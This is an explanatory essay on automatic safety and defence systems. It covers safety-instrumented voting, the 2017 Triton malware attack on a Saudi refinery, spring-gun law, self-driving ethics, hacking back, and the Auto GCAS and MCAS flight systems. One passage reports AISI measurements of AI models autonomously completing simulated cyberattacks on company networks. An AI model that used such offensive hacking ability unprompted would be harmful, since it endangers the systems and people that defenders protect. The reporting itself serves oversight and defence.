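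The table also shows why two-out-of-three is so popular. Once shared causes are included, it misses dangers almost as rarely as one-out-of-two and trips needlessly about a twentieth as often. Suppose that a spurious trip costs $50,000, as in the earlier reactor example, and that dangerous pressure occurs once in ten years. Moving from one-out-of-two to two-out-of-three then saves about $4,200 a year in spurious trips, but raises the yearly chance that a danger goes unanswered by about 4 in a million. On cost alone, one-out-of-two is worthwhile only if an accident would cost more than about $1 billion. Some accidents would, but one-out-of-two also leads to more restarts because it trips more often.

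These calculations cover only the sensors. The system fails if the sensors, the logic solver or the valves fail, so engineers add the three chances of failure. Lundteigen and Rausand's slides give a failure rate of 8 per million hours for a valve deep in an undersea oil well, with a test every six months. By the single-component formula, such a valve would not work about 1.8% of the time, or 1 in 57, so better voting among the sensors would hardly reduce the system's chance of failure.

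Maintenance can matter even more. In another of their examples, two sensors protect a process, and repairing one takes a month. If staff disconnect both sensors and keep the process running during the repair, the chance of missing a danger rises from 1 in 39,000 to about 1 in 670. If they disconnect only the broken one, it rises to about 1 in 16,000. If they stop the process until the repair is finished, the repair adds no risk of this kind.

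PTQ (2024), a refining trade magazine, tells readers to use its similar formulas only to compare arrangements, never for real calculations. The fuller versions in The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) treat failures that the equipment detects itself separately from hidden ones, with a different shared fraction for each. But they still need realistic values for λ and β. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) advises plants to keep revising their calculations based on how the equipment actually performs.

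### The Triton attack of 2017

All these calculations treat failures as random. In 2017, however, attackers broke into the safety system of Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, and installed malware that investigators later named Triton. It targeted the plant's Triconex safety controllers, made by the French company Schneider Electric.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the attackers designed Triton to stop the safety system from working while making it appear to run normally. The plant would have kept producing, and nobody would have known that the emergency shutdown was missing until they needed it. At worst, this could have led to an explosion or a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide. The US government blames a Russian state research institute and has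 charged one of its employees, though no court has tested the charges.

The first sign came on a Saturday in June 2017, when a Triconex controller took part of the plant offline for no obvious reason. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) reports that Julian Gutmanis, who helped respond to the later shutdown, said Schneider Electric had blamed the trip on a mechanical fault. Schneider Electric replied that it had not been on site. It said the plant had removed the controller's main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California, but disconnecting them from the power had cleared their memory, so the laboratory could only test the hardware, which worked.

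After the plant restarted, the attackers remained in its systems for two more months. One evening in early August, two emergency shutdown systems stopped part of the complex. E&E News reports that the engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. This time staff suspected an attack, and investigators found that Triton had compromised six controllers. That part of the complex stayed down for more than a week.

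The attackers probably didn't mean to shut the plant down. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) says that bugs in Triton caused an anomaly that several controllers detected, and the plant then automatically went into its safe state. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) adds that the shutdown began when a check on the controllers' code failed. Without the bugs, the malware might have stayed hidden until a real emergency.

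The June trip looked spurious because no pressure or temperature had passed its limit. But the laboratory found no fault in the controller, which left the trip unexplained and should have made an attack seem more likely. Removing the processors had destroyed the evidence. Plant staff can avoid this by copying a controller's memory before disconnecting it, if the process is already in a safe state and the copying doesn't delay anything urgent.

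Triton also weakens the case that fewer trips are always better. If the controllers had tolerated small internal errors to keep production going, the plant might have continued running without a working shutdown system.

Adding more voting processors wouldn't have helped much. A Triconex controller already has three, which protects the plant if one of them breaks. But an attacker who can load the same program into all three can make them fail together, so β, the share of failures that affect all of them at once, is 100% for this kind of attack.

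Better separation between the plant's control and safety systems would have helped. The attackers reached the safety system through the control system, and the two were connected in some way, according to Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?*. Each controller also had a physical key that could block reprogramming, but staff had left some keys in the position that allowed it. The FBI recommends keeping safety systems on an isolated network, using one-way links to send their data out, and displaying an alarm whenever a key is in the "program" position.

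### What security measures may not switch off

Suppose the plant's monitoring software detects a possible intruder, but every pressure and temperature is normal. Those readings would not trigger the safety instrumented system. The security system might lock accounts, block network traffic or disconnect the plant from outside networks, and any of these could stop operators from running the process.

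IEC 62443, the international family of standards for industrial cybersecurity, deals with this through the idea of an essential function. This is a function that the plant needs to keep people safe or the process under control. Essential functions include the emergency shutdown, the ordinary control of the process, and the operators' ability to see what is happening and change it. Security measures must not disable them. In practice this means that:

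- the accounts operators need in an emergency should not lock, even briefly, after several wrong passwords;
- the emergency shutdown must work without waiting for anyone to prove who they are;
- a flood of network traffic must not stop the shutdown from acting;
- if a firewall closes every connection to the outside, the process must be able to carry on alone, which engineers call island mode.

The earlier example, in which an operator mistypes a password while pressure rises, would break the rule on accounts. The standard also describes a supervisor override for plants that need stronger protection. A supervisor can suspend the normal permissions for a limited time so that an operator can open a valve that normally requires someone else's authority. The plant can review the decision afterwards.

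An account that never locks lets an attacker keep guessing passwords. A plant can reduce this danger by restricting the account to a console in a staffed control room and alerting security after repeated failed logins. An attacker then has to enter the room and get past the staff. These safeguards work less well at an unstaffed remote pumping station, where an operator may be able to log in only over the network.

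NIST's rule that security must not impair safety also limits automatic blocking. A filter that drops suspicious messages may drop a legitimate one, and a controller that stops receiving readings may shut the process down or hold a valve in the wrong position. The rule therefore rarely allows automatic blocking on a link that carries essential commands, unless the plant has shown that it can run safely without that link. The FBI's advice after Triton relies on barriers that engineers put in place before an attack, such as separate networks and locked cabinets, and does not include cutting connections automatically during one.

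Automatic blocking is easier to justify at the boundary between the office network and the plant than inside the plant. Closing that boundary may cut off the company's production reports and remote support, but a plant that can run in island mode keeps its control system and emergency shutdown. Inside the plant, the software can alert people and let them decide. They will be slower, and a fast attacker may do some damage in the meantime, but the safety instrumented system can still act if the process becomes dangerous.

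That argument fails if the intruder may have reached the safety system itself. The plant is then like Lundteigen and Rausand's process with both sensors disconnected, except that nobody knows how long the repair will take. Operators should normally shut it down in controlled stages to reduce the surges and flaring, even though no limit has been passed. People should make this decision when there is time, because attackers could trigger an automatic stop by faking an intrusion.

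### When the response lets the attacker in

Even a correct response can leave a plant more exposed than before. Podder, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Graph*, looked for such cases by combining three kinds of diagram that different specialists normally draw separately. Attack graphs show how an intruder can move from one computer to another. Fault trees show how small failures combine into large ones. Event trees show, step by step, what operators and protective equipment do after a fault. Earlier models mostly stopped at the fault and left out the effects of the response.

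The researchers translated the combined model into a planning problem, like planning a robot's route. The software starts with an intruder in the office network and searches for any sequence of attacks, faults and safety responses that ends in a chosen disaster.

They applied this to a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a chemical plant that researchers have long used as a standard test case. Their model contained 32 faults and about 190 safety steps, and the disaster they chose was a ruptured reactor. With attacks and faults alone, the software found a way to disturb the reactor's pressure but no way to rupture the reactor. It found a way to cause the rupture when the researchers added the safety responses.

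The intruder's new route depended on a sensible precaution. After a pressure sensor fails, the plant's procedure requires staff to inspect the controller's program from an engineering computer that is normally off the network. Connecting that computer exposed it to the intruder, so an operator could make the disaster possible by following the procedure correctly.

Podder and colleagues also tried different choices by the operator. When the operator skipped the inspection, that route to the disaster disappeared. This is a poor reason to skip it, because the inspection might reveal that someone has tampered with the controller. The researchers recommend isolating the engineering computer during the inspection or adding security controls around it. They used the software to confirm that the original sequence no longer worked when the intruder couldn't reach the computer.

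"Unreachable" and "reachable" here describe the model. The software can find only sequences built from the attacks, faults and procedures in the model, so the disaster might have been reachable by some other route even without the safety responses. The model assumes that the intruder is already in the office network and uses only known vulnerabilities. It also assumes that the plant's configuration is fixed and that each safety step has a definite outcome, although real valves sometimes stick and operators sometimes hesitate. It gives no probabilities, so managers can't use it to tell whether a route is a serious danger or a remote possibility.

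The researchers replayed the sequence on a test bench of virtual machines connected to the simulated plant, which shows that the steps work together when run, not just in the diagram. But they tested only one simulated plant, and the weakness was in one procedure. A factory that already inspects its controllers from an isolated computer would not have this weakness.

Events at Petro Rabigh provide some evidence that the problem is real. Gutmanis says that after the June trip, Schneider Electric recommended moving the safety system to a more secure network design. He thought this was good advice for a new plant but dangerous during an incident, because it could expose administrators' passwords to a system that the attackers still controlled. After the August shutdown, the security team changed passwords and added a second login step, but the attackers found a way to intercept its codes.

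The search is quick. It took 0.8 seconds on the Tennessee Eastman model and minutes on models five times as large in every respect, although the time rose about eightfold whenever the sequence doubled in length. Most of the work is describing the plant accurately, which experts have to redo when its equipment or procedures change. But a plant needs no software for this particular weakness, because the FBI had already advised in 2022 that engineering computers for safety systems should never connect to any other network.

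## How much harm may an automatic defence do to other people?

On the usual view, a robotaxi or a door controller can't suffer and has no stake in its own survival, so wrecking it wrongs only the people who own it or depend on it. A future machine that could suffer might have a claim of its own, but hardly anyone would say this of a valve controller. What engineers call self-protection is therefore, morally, the defence of someone's property or of other people, rather than self-defence. Which of the two it is matters, because people may use much more force to save a life than to save a car.

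Suppose a thief starts cutting the copper cables out of a hospital's only backup generator during a power cut, while ten patients are on ventilators. The generator may be worth $50,000, but losing it could kill all ten patients. A defence that injured the thief could be justified to protect them, even if the generator has no rights. An hour later, mains power returns. The thief, the generator and its sensors haven't changed, but the same defence would now injure someone only to protect $50,000 of equipment.

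The force a machine may use can thus depend on facts outside the machine. A generator's controller can check whether the mains are on, but a mobile-phone mast's controller can't easily detect whether someone is using the mast to call an ambulance. Owners will also be tempted to describe ordinary equipment as life-saving, so a machine should count as property unless its owner can say whose life depends on it and how soon its loss would put them in danger.

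A human guard may use force because he reasonably fears for his life. A robot that replaces him never has that justification, so it should use less force than he may. It should let itself be wrecked if the only way to save itself is to injure someone and nobody else is in danger.

### What a sensor can and cannot tell

Law and ethics usually allow defensive force only if it is necessary and proportionate. Force is necessary if nothing milder would stop the threat, and proportionate if the harm it does is not excessive compared with the harm it prevents. The threat must normally also be imminent, leaving no time to get help.

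Imminence is the easiest to measure, at least for physical hazards. A car can calculate the seconds left before a collision, and a plant's control system can calculate when rising pressure will reach the limit. There is no comparable way to measure what a person intends. A camera can detect a man holding a hammer beside a car, but he may be a roofer on his way to work, and if the car waits until he swings, it has only a fraction of a second to respond.

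Software can check whether a defence is necessary by comparing its possible responses and rejecting any that is harsher than it needs to be. But it can only compare the responses its designer gave it. If a machine has only a siren and a gun, the gun will pass this check whenever the siren fails. That is a fault in the design, because the designer could have added a stronger door or a line to the police.

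Proportionality is the hardest requirement, because it depends on who is responsible for the threat as well as on the amount of harm. The threshold rule for the reactor adds up losses no matter who bears them. But most people would let a woman kill three attackers if this were the only way to save her life, and would not let her kill one bystander for the same purpose. Sensors cannot detect guilt, and someone pulling at the door of a locked car may be a robber or a passer-by who has noticed smoke inside. A careful designer would therefore limit the machine to responses that would still be tolerable if the person turned out to be innocent.

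### The spring-gun cases

The closest legal precedent is the spring gun, which fires automatically when someone disturbs a wire. English landowners set these guns after the Napoleonic Wars, when many hungry people trespassed in search of food, as the Court of Appeal recounts in *R v Cockburn* (2008).

Holbrook, the defendant in the best-known English case, grew expensive tulips in a walled garden almost a mile from his home. After thieves took flowers and roots worth more than £20, he set a spring gun there and ran its wires across the paths at about knee height. He posted no warning. According to Quimbee's *Bird v. Holbrook*, a summary for law students, a nineteen-year-old named Bird entered the garden to catch an escaped peafowl, and the gun wounded him badly above the knee.

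Bird won his case in 1828. Under the common law of the time, an injured trespasser's claim depended on whether the owner had warned him of the danger. But Burrough, one of the judges in *Bird v Holbrook*, gave a broader reason. He said that even if Holbrook had been present, he could not lawfully have detained Bird, and that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly."

Other judges had avoided that principle. *Johnson v. Patterson*, a Connecticut case from 1840, reports the argument of an English judge, Holroyd, that a trespasser who knows about the gun and enters anyway is the one who fires it. An absent owner, on this reasoning, also has no gentler means available. A modern company could make the same argument about a robot with a warning sign on it. A warning helps people who can read it and have a choice about entering, but it doesn't help a small child or make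 a leg wound a proportionate response to the theft of a tulip.

Parliament had banned spring guns in 1827, too late to affect Bird's case. Section 31 of the *Offences against the Person Act 1861*, which still applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, makes it a crime to set a spring gun, man trap "or other engine" intended to kill or seriously injure a trespasser or anyone else who comes into contact with it. The section allows ordinary traps for vermin, and devices set inside a home between sunset and sunrise to protect it, when the people inside may be asleep and in danger. The exception for homes is still risky, because a firefighter may also come in at night.

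Prosecutors rarely use the section, but they did against Nigel Cockburn. He had hung a heavy steel object with about twenty protruding nails inside his shed, so that it swung down when someone opened the door. In July 2006 it hit an army officer taking part in a lawful search, and a nail punctured the forearm he had raised to protect his face. Cockburn argued that the object was not an "engine" because only gravity moved it. The Court of Appeal rejected this and said that the prosecution could prove intent by showing that he had recognised the risk of death or serious injury.

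Under an earlier decision, section 31 may not cover electronic defences. In *Munks* (1964), a man wired a French window to give his wife a severe electric shock if she tried to get in. The court held that the wires were not an "engine", because the word meant a mechanical device. The judges in Cockburn's case read "engine" more broadly but did not overturn that ruling. An electrified door handle may therefore fall outside section 31 while a swinging weight falls within it, although other offences, such as assault, might still apply.

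The leading American case concerns a trap set in an empty farmhouse. In 1967, after about ten years of break-ins, Edward and Bertha Briney tied a shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from its trigger to the bedroom door. Edward first aimed the gun at stomach height, then lowered it to the legs at Bertha's suggestion. A month later Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and fruit jars, opened the door, and the gun destroyed much of his lower leg. The criminal court fined him $50 for the theft. When he sued the Brineys, a jury awarded him $30,000, including $10,000 in punitive damages.

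In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld an award of damages to a thief shot by a spring gun in an unoccupied farmhouse. An owner may use reasonable force to protect property, but not force that is likely to kill or seriously injure, unless the intruder is committing a violent crime or endangering someone's life. The court relied on the principle that an owner may not do with a device what he could not do in person. Otherwise, anyone could avoid the limits on force by building a machine to use it.

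A trap also goes off regardless of who triggers it. The court lists earlier cases in which one trap killed a policeman who opened the unlocked door of a shoe repair shop, and another, a gun attached to the window of a chilli stand, killed a boy.

One judge, Larson, dissented because he thought the jury should have decided whether the Brineys intended to shoot anyone. They said they had only wanted to frighten intruders, and a robot's manufacturer could make a similar defence. Intention does affect how much we blame people, but Edward Briney never explained why a gun meant to frighten people had to be loaded. Iowa has since made this defence much harder. The Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) makes it a crime to set a trap for people that can cause serious injury, and its wording does not require an intent to cause that injury.

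*The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots* (Meyerowitz, 2019) connects the Briney case with robots that patrol buildings. A robot with cameras might have detected that Bird was chasing a peafowl, so part of the complaint about traps doesn't apply to it. But using a robot doesn't give the owner any extra right to use force. The robot may do no more than its owner could lawfully do in its place, and it should usually do less, because the owner would understand more of what he saw.

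On this reasoning, an empty robotaxi may not injure a vandal to save its windows. The spring-gun cases don't settle what the car could have done to protect Sherman Watson, because a person in the car who believed the attackers would kill him could have used force against them. The cases also don't rule out every dangerous automatic system. A carbon dioxide fire-suppression system can kill, but its designers intend it to put out a fire and try to get everyone out before it releases the gas.

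### Life before property

An automatic defence can harm bystanders as well as attackers. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) wrote twenty rules for handling this risk on the road. The transport minister appointed the commission, and former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio chaired it. Its members included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen.

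The commission put human life before property and animals. If a car can avoid injuring a person by wrecking itself or a parked van, it must do so. This agrees with the spring-gun cases and with the view that a machine's own survival has no special weight.

The commission concluded, however, that no program could settle a choice between one human life and another beyond ethical dispute, because too much depends on the particular situation and on how the people in it behave. It also noted that under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully, though a court may later decide that he was not to blame. A programmer who wrote the same act into software would be making a general rule out of something a court might excuse in one frightened driver.

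The commission said that software must not choose between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, or offset one victim against another, but it accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. These positions can be reconciled. If software brakes earlier and cuts injuries from ten a year to six, it lowers the risk for everyone, and nobody knows in advance whom it will save. Steering into one cyclist to spare three pedestrians, by contrast, picks out a particular person to be hurt.

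The commission also said that people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who don't. A car may not mount the pavement and hit a pedestrian to save its passengers, who chose to ride in it. Germany's later driving statute adopted some of the commission's ideas.

The rules fit attacks less well, because the commission wrote them mainly for accidents. A man smashing a car's windscreen is involved in the danger, and treating him differently because of what he is doing isn't discrimination by age or sex. The rules therefore leave open how much force the car may use against him. But they forbid the car from reversing over someone behind it who has done nothing, even to save its passenger.

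The commission also required a car to reach a "safe condition" without human help in an emergency, much like the minimal risk condition. It wanted countries to agree on what counts as a safe condition.

### Braking is also a choice

The philosopher Patrick Lin argues that having the car brake or hand control to a person does not avoid these questions. Braking hard on a wet road, or with a lorry close behind, may cause the crash it is meant to prevent. Some simulator experiments suggest that a distracted driver may need up to 40 seconds to understand what is happening, whereas an emergency may allow only a second or two.

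Lin also argues that programmers carry more responsibility than drivers. People usually forgive a driver who is startled by a deer and swerves into another car, because he had only a split second to react. A programmer has months to decide how the car should respond to a deer. If she programs it to brake in every case, she has decided who will bear the risk when braking is the wrong response.

One reply is that braking works in most emergencies, and that a simple rule is easier to test and easier for other drivers to predict. Lin accepts that the benefits may outweigh the risks overall, but he doubts that this settles the question. His examples show why a more elaborate rule could be worse. If a car has to hit one of two motorcyclists, hitting the one wearing a helmet would probably do less harm, but it would penalise riders for protecting themselves. He compares software that makes such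 choices to a targeting system.

Lin is right that a default response is still a decision. In the attacks on Waymo's passengers, staying still was a choice too, and the passengers bore the risk. But it doesn't follow that a car should calculate whom to hit. A company can keep braking as the default, find the situations in which braking regularly fails, and write exceptions for those.

### Striking back at an attacker's computer

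A computer system can go further than a car by attacking the computer that is attacking it. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, distinguishes defence on an organisation's own network, such as blocking harmful traffic, from action on someone else's, known as "hacking back". Hacking back might mean deleting stolen files, disabling the attacker's software or shutting down their computer.

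The argument for doing this automatically is mostly about speed. MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign* reports the FBI's warning that some attackers now go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Stener's *Delegating Hacking Back* describes American law enforcement as under-resourced and overburdened, so the police may be too slow to help. Disabling an attacker's equipment might also protect other people, because an attacker who is only blocked can try another company.

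The computer that sends an attack often belongs to another victim. Suppose criminals flood a hospital's website from 1,000 hijacked computers. Even if a detector correctly identifies every computer, a counterattack would hit 1,000 innocent owners and none of the criminals. Similarly, a counterattack that disabled the hijacked heating controllers in Lappeenranta would have left the tenants without heat, just as the attack did.

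Aspen Digital's *So You Want to Hack Back* warns that even if the defender finds the right computer, the damage can spread to connected systems that played no part in the attack, and the attacker may retaliate. Automation makes escalation more likely. If two companies' systems treat each other's responses as new attacks and respond within a second, they could exchange 300 attacks in five minutes. A third party could start such an exchange by making an attack on one company seem to come from the other.

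The strongest objection to striking back at an attacker's computer is usually that it is unnecessary. If a company can stop an intruder by closing an account or disconnecting a server, it doesn't need to damage a computer elsewhere. Striking back is more plausibly necessary when a flood of traffic fills the company's internet connection before the company can filter it, but the internet provider can often block that traffic upstream. Once an attack is over, striking back is punishment or an attempt to recover stolen data, not defence against an imminent threat.

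A company can hide a beacon in a file to signal the file's location if someone steals it. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits* calls this a "grayer area" but says that a beacon designed to cause damage looks more like hacking back.

### The worm that repaired computers

Acting on other people's computers can be unsafe even when the intentions are good. In August 2003 a worm called Blaster spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and another worm, Welchia, soon followed. According to Internet News' *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*, Welchia broke into computers, deleted Blaster, then tried to download and install Microsoft's fix for the flaw and restart the machine.

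This might have helped the owner of a single computer, although the owner had not agreed to it. But Welchia also sent out so many messages that it overloaded company networks. The security firm Symantec reported severe disruption at large companies and said that the worm was preventing their staff from cleaning up after Blaster. Rowe (2003), an assistant vice president at Oakland University in Michigan, told colleagues elsewhere that Welchia had effectively stopped all traffic on the university's network, which was also affected by a power cut.

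The worm reached the US State Department the following month. Internet News' *Welchia Hits State Department Computers* reports that the worm slowed the network embassies used to screen visa applicants. It also reports that the department cut communications between its offices at home and abroad while it disinfected the network.

Whoever wrote Welchia may have judged its effect on one computer correctly but overlooked the effect of thousands of copies running at once, which a test on a single machine would not have revealed. The affected organisations had no way to stop it except by removing it from their own computers.

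### What American law allows in 2026

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits access to a computer without authorisation. According to Aspen Digital, the prevailing view is that it bans private parties from hacking back, whether a person or a program does it. Congress has twice declined to create an exception. Stener says legislators worried about foreign policy, legal immunity and identifying attackers.

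The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), which President Trump issued on 12 August 2026, lets vetted American companies spy on or disrupt foreign criminal groups, but only on the government's behalf and under its control. Two federal directors must review every operation and approve it in writing before the company acts. They may not approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone. A program that strikes back on its own, seconds after an attack, could not meet these conditions.

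If a company finds that it has gone beyond what the directors approved, it must stop, limit the damage and report the mistake. The memorandum's examples of such mistakes all involve Americans or computers in the United States. A clinic abroad whose hijacked computer falls within an approved operation seems to have less protection. Under the memorandum, a foreign group also counts as independent of its government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. Because attackers are hard to identify, this makes it easier to hit a foreign state's agents by mistake.

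The law firm Cooley's analysis, *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026), finds it unclear whether someone harmed by a participating company could still sue that company. DiMolfetta's *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (2026) reported in mid-October that the government was still hiring leaders for the programme and had not decided how to pay or protect companies.

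Companies can still defend their own networks as fast as they like. The FBI's campaign, which began on 30 November, encourages them to prepare for automated intrusions by deciding in advance who can act in an emergency, and to cut off an attacker who has taken over an account.

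## When may the machine overrule a human, and the human the machine?

Isaac Asimov gave the best-known answer in a 1942 short story. His first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm by doing nothing. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. The third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others, so self-protection ranks below both human safety and obedience.

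This ordering suits a robot alone with a trustworthy owner. It works badly for a machine under attack, because the second law doesn't limit who may give the orders. A thief could tell a security robot to switch itself off, and it would have to obey unless it could foresee that someone would get hurt. The first law also assumes that a robot can recognise people and predict what will harm them. A gas system that can't detect whether a room is empty can't do this.

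In 2009 the researchers Robin Murphy and David Woods rewrote Asimov's laws of robotics for real machines. Their first law forbids people to deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second requires a robot to respond to people according to their roles, so it may ignore a hacker or ask a junior worker to get a supervisor's confirmation. The third gives a robot enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as control passes smoothly to others when it does.

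The condition about smooth transfer applies in both directions. A robot that locks out its operator to save itself breaks the third law, and so does a car that suddenly hands control to a sleeping driver. Murphy and Woods didn't think the human should always win. They accepted that a pilot may be unable to override some of the commands that keep an aircraft within its limits when there is very little time to react.

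### How fast can a person take over?

In a driving simulator in 2017, Eriksson and Stanton, at the University of Southampton, measured how long 26 people travelling at 70 mph (113 km/h) needed to take back control from the automation when asked, with no emergency and no deadline. The quickest took 1.9 seconds, in which a car at that speed covers 60 metres, and the slowest took 25.7 seconds, or 800 metres. Drivers typically needed about four and a half seconds if they had been watching the road and about six if they had been reading.

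People react faster in a crisis, but a driver can have both hands on the wheel and still not understand the situation. This is why some of the estimates Lin relies on are as long as 40 seconds.

AI models' growing ability to hack without help puts another kind of pressure on people. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of a hacking task by the time a human expert would need for it. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of task the best models completed 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. A later version of Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on small company networks, succeeding in six of ten attempts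 at one and three of ten at the other.

These figures measure how much a model can do alone, not how fast it works. The important change for a defender is that an attack may no longer pause while a person decides the next step. AISI also gave the models an easy target, since the simulated networks had no defenders and the attacker started inside. The results support letting software close an account within seconds, but they are much weaker evidence for letting it shut down a refinery.

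A person can step in only if they are paying attention. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her nearly six seconds before the crash. But Uber had disabled emergency braking while the software was driving, to prevent erratic stops, and relied on a safety driver to intervene instead. The driver had been looking at her phone.

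Even attentive people can fail if they have to take control suddenly. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, as its designers intended when speed readings become unreliable, and the startled crew put the aircraft into a stall from which they never recovered. All 228 people aboard died. Disconnecting was hardly a mistake, since the autopilot couldn't have kept flying safely on bad data. But the pilots then had to diagnose the problem and fly the aircraft by hand at the same time, at night, with almost no preparation.

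### The automatic rescue on the F-16

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because a hard turn has drained the blood from their brains, or because they have lost track of which way is up. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes a US defence analysis which found that the rate of such crashes had not changed despite numerous ground-warning systems. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning. A warning early enough for a confused pilot comes far too early for an alert one who is flying low on purpose, so pilots turn the system off.

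The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a jet to keep it from hitting the ground. It locates the jet on a digital terrain map and compares its projected path with the ground ahead. If it predicts an imminent collision, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists Auto GCAS's three design principles in order of priority: do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the collision. Ranking the system's main purpose last makes sense because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off and would do so if it interfered with their flying, and it could then save nobody. The researchers interviewed 15 test pilots, who cared most about the system's record of avoiding false alarms.

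To learn what pilots would consider a nuisance, the developers had them fly towards terrain and pull up by hand when they reached their comfort limit. The pilots then rated how anxious they had felt, in case they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The results fitted well with the rule that a recovery doesn't feel premature if it starts no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would clear the ground. Those 1.5 seconds have to cover all the errors in the map, the sensors and the model of the aircraft.

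The pull-up also has to be sharp. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that pilots may see a gentle pull-up as unnecessary, because they could have waited and made a sharper one themselves.

The system works in practice. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, describes a student who passed out in a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet (1,340 metres) in seconds, while his instructor radioed him to recover. Auto GCAS levelled the jet and climbed. The US Air Force's research laboratory, AFRL, has counted 11 pilots and 10 aircraft saved, the latest in July 2020, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives a higher count of 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Both organisations helped to build the system, so they have an interest in the numbers, but it is hard to explain how a jet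 could pull up with its pilot unconscious unless the system worked. The higher count already exceeds the ten lives the Air Force once expected the system to save over the F-16's remaining service.

Auto GCAS's success could lead pilots to trust it too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that such pilots may fly more recklessly and treat the system as a combat tool. Two arrows on the display move toward each other as an automatic recovery approaches, which helps pilots anticipate it but could also help them fly closer to the point where it triggers.

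Engineers also had to decide how far a pilot could resist a recovery once it had begun. NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, quotes Mark Skoog of NASA as saying that tests showed the jet could lose hundreds of extra feet of height if the pilot overrode the system for 0.3 seconds during a hard pull-up. The design Skoog describes therefore ignores the pilot's roll and yaw commands but lets the pilot pull up harder. The pilot can cancel the recovery by pressing a paddle switch on the stick or pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force (about 85 newtons).

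### How MCAS overruled its pilots

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) also moved an aircraft's controls without the pilots' approval. It pushed the nose of the 737 MAX down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, appeared too high. In October 2018 in Indonesia and March 2019 in Ethiopia, MCAS acted repeatedly on false readings from one sensor. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*.

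The US aviation regulator, FAA (2020), listed three safety issues with MCAS itself: its use of a single sensor, a reset that produced repeated commands, and how far it could move the tail. The reset matters most to who overrules whom. When the pilots corrected the nose with the switches on the control column, MCAS reset and, a few seconds later, pushed the nose down again. On the Indonesian flight, the captain countered it more than 20 times. The software could not detect that the pilots disagreed, so it could push the nose down again after each correction.

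An override is of little use if pilots can't operate it at the speed where they need it. Pilots could stop MCAS completely by cutting the power to the motor that moved the tail, but first they had to recognise the problem, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual until the first crash. The Ethiopian crew did cut the power. By then they were flying so fast that they couldn't turn the tail's manual wheel, and once the power was back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

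| | Auto GCAS | MCAS as first built | MCAS after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence it uses | The jet's predicted path and a map of the ground | One angle-of-attack sensor | Two angle-of-attack sensors, compared |
| After it acts | Returns control to the pilot | Could act again after each correction | Acts only once |
| How the pilot resists | Pulls harder, or cancels with a switch on the stick | Had to cut the power to the tail motor | Pulls back on the control column |

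The last column follows Boeing's *737 Updates* and AviationPros' *FAA Finalizes its Plan for the Return of Boeing's 737 MAX*. A disagreement between two sensors shows that one is wrong, but not which one. That is enough here, because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. If they couldn't, Boeing would have needed a third sensor to identify the faulty one, as a plant does with two-out-of-three voting.

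Whether a mistake sent the aircraft up or down probably mattered even more than the number of sensors. A needless recovery by Auto GCAS usually leaves the jet higher than it was and is over in seconds, whereas a mistaken activation of the original MCAS pushed an airliner towards the ground and could happen again. Relying on a single sensor would have been safer if MCAS had pushed weakly and only once.

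The comparison is a little unfair to Boeing, because Auto GCAS protects fighter jets flown by military pilots who train with it, while airlines fly the 737 MAX all over the world. But the military system also had about thirty years of development, and its final test programme included 1,670 automatic pull-ups. AVweb reports that the international panel that reviewed MCAS found that nobody had evaluated it as a complete function during certification.

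### Four ways to divide authority

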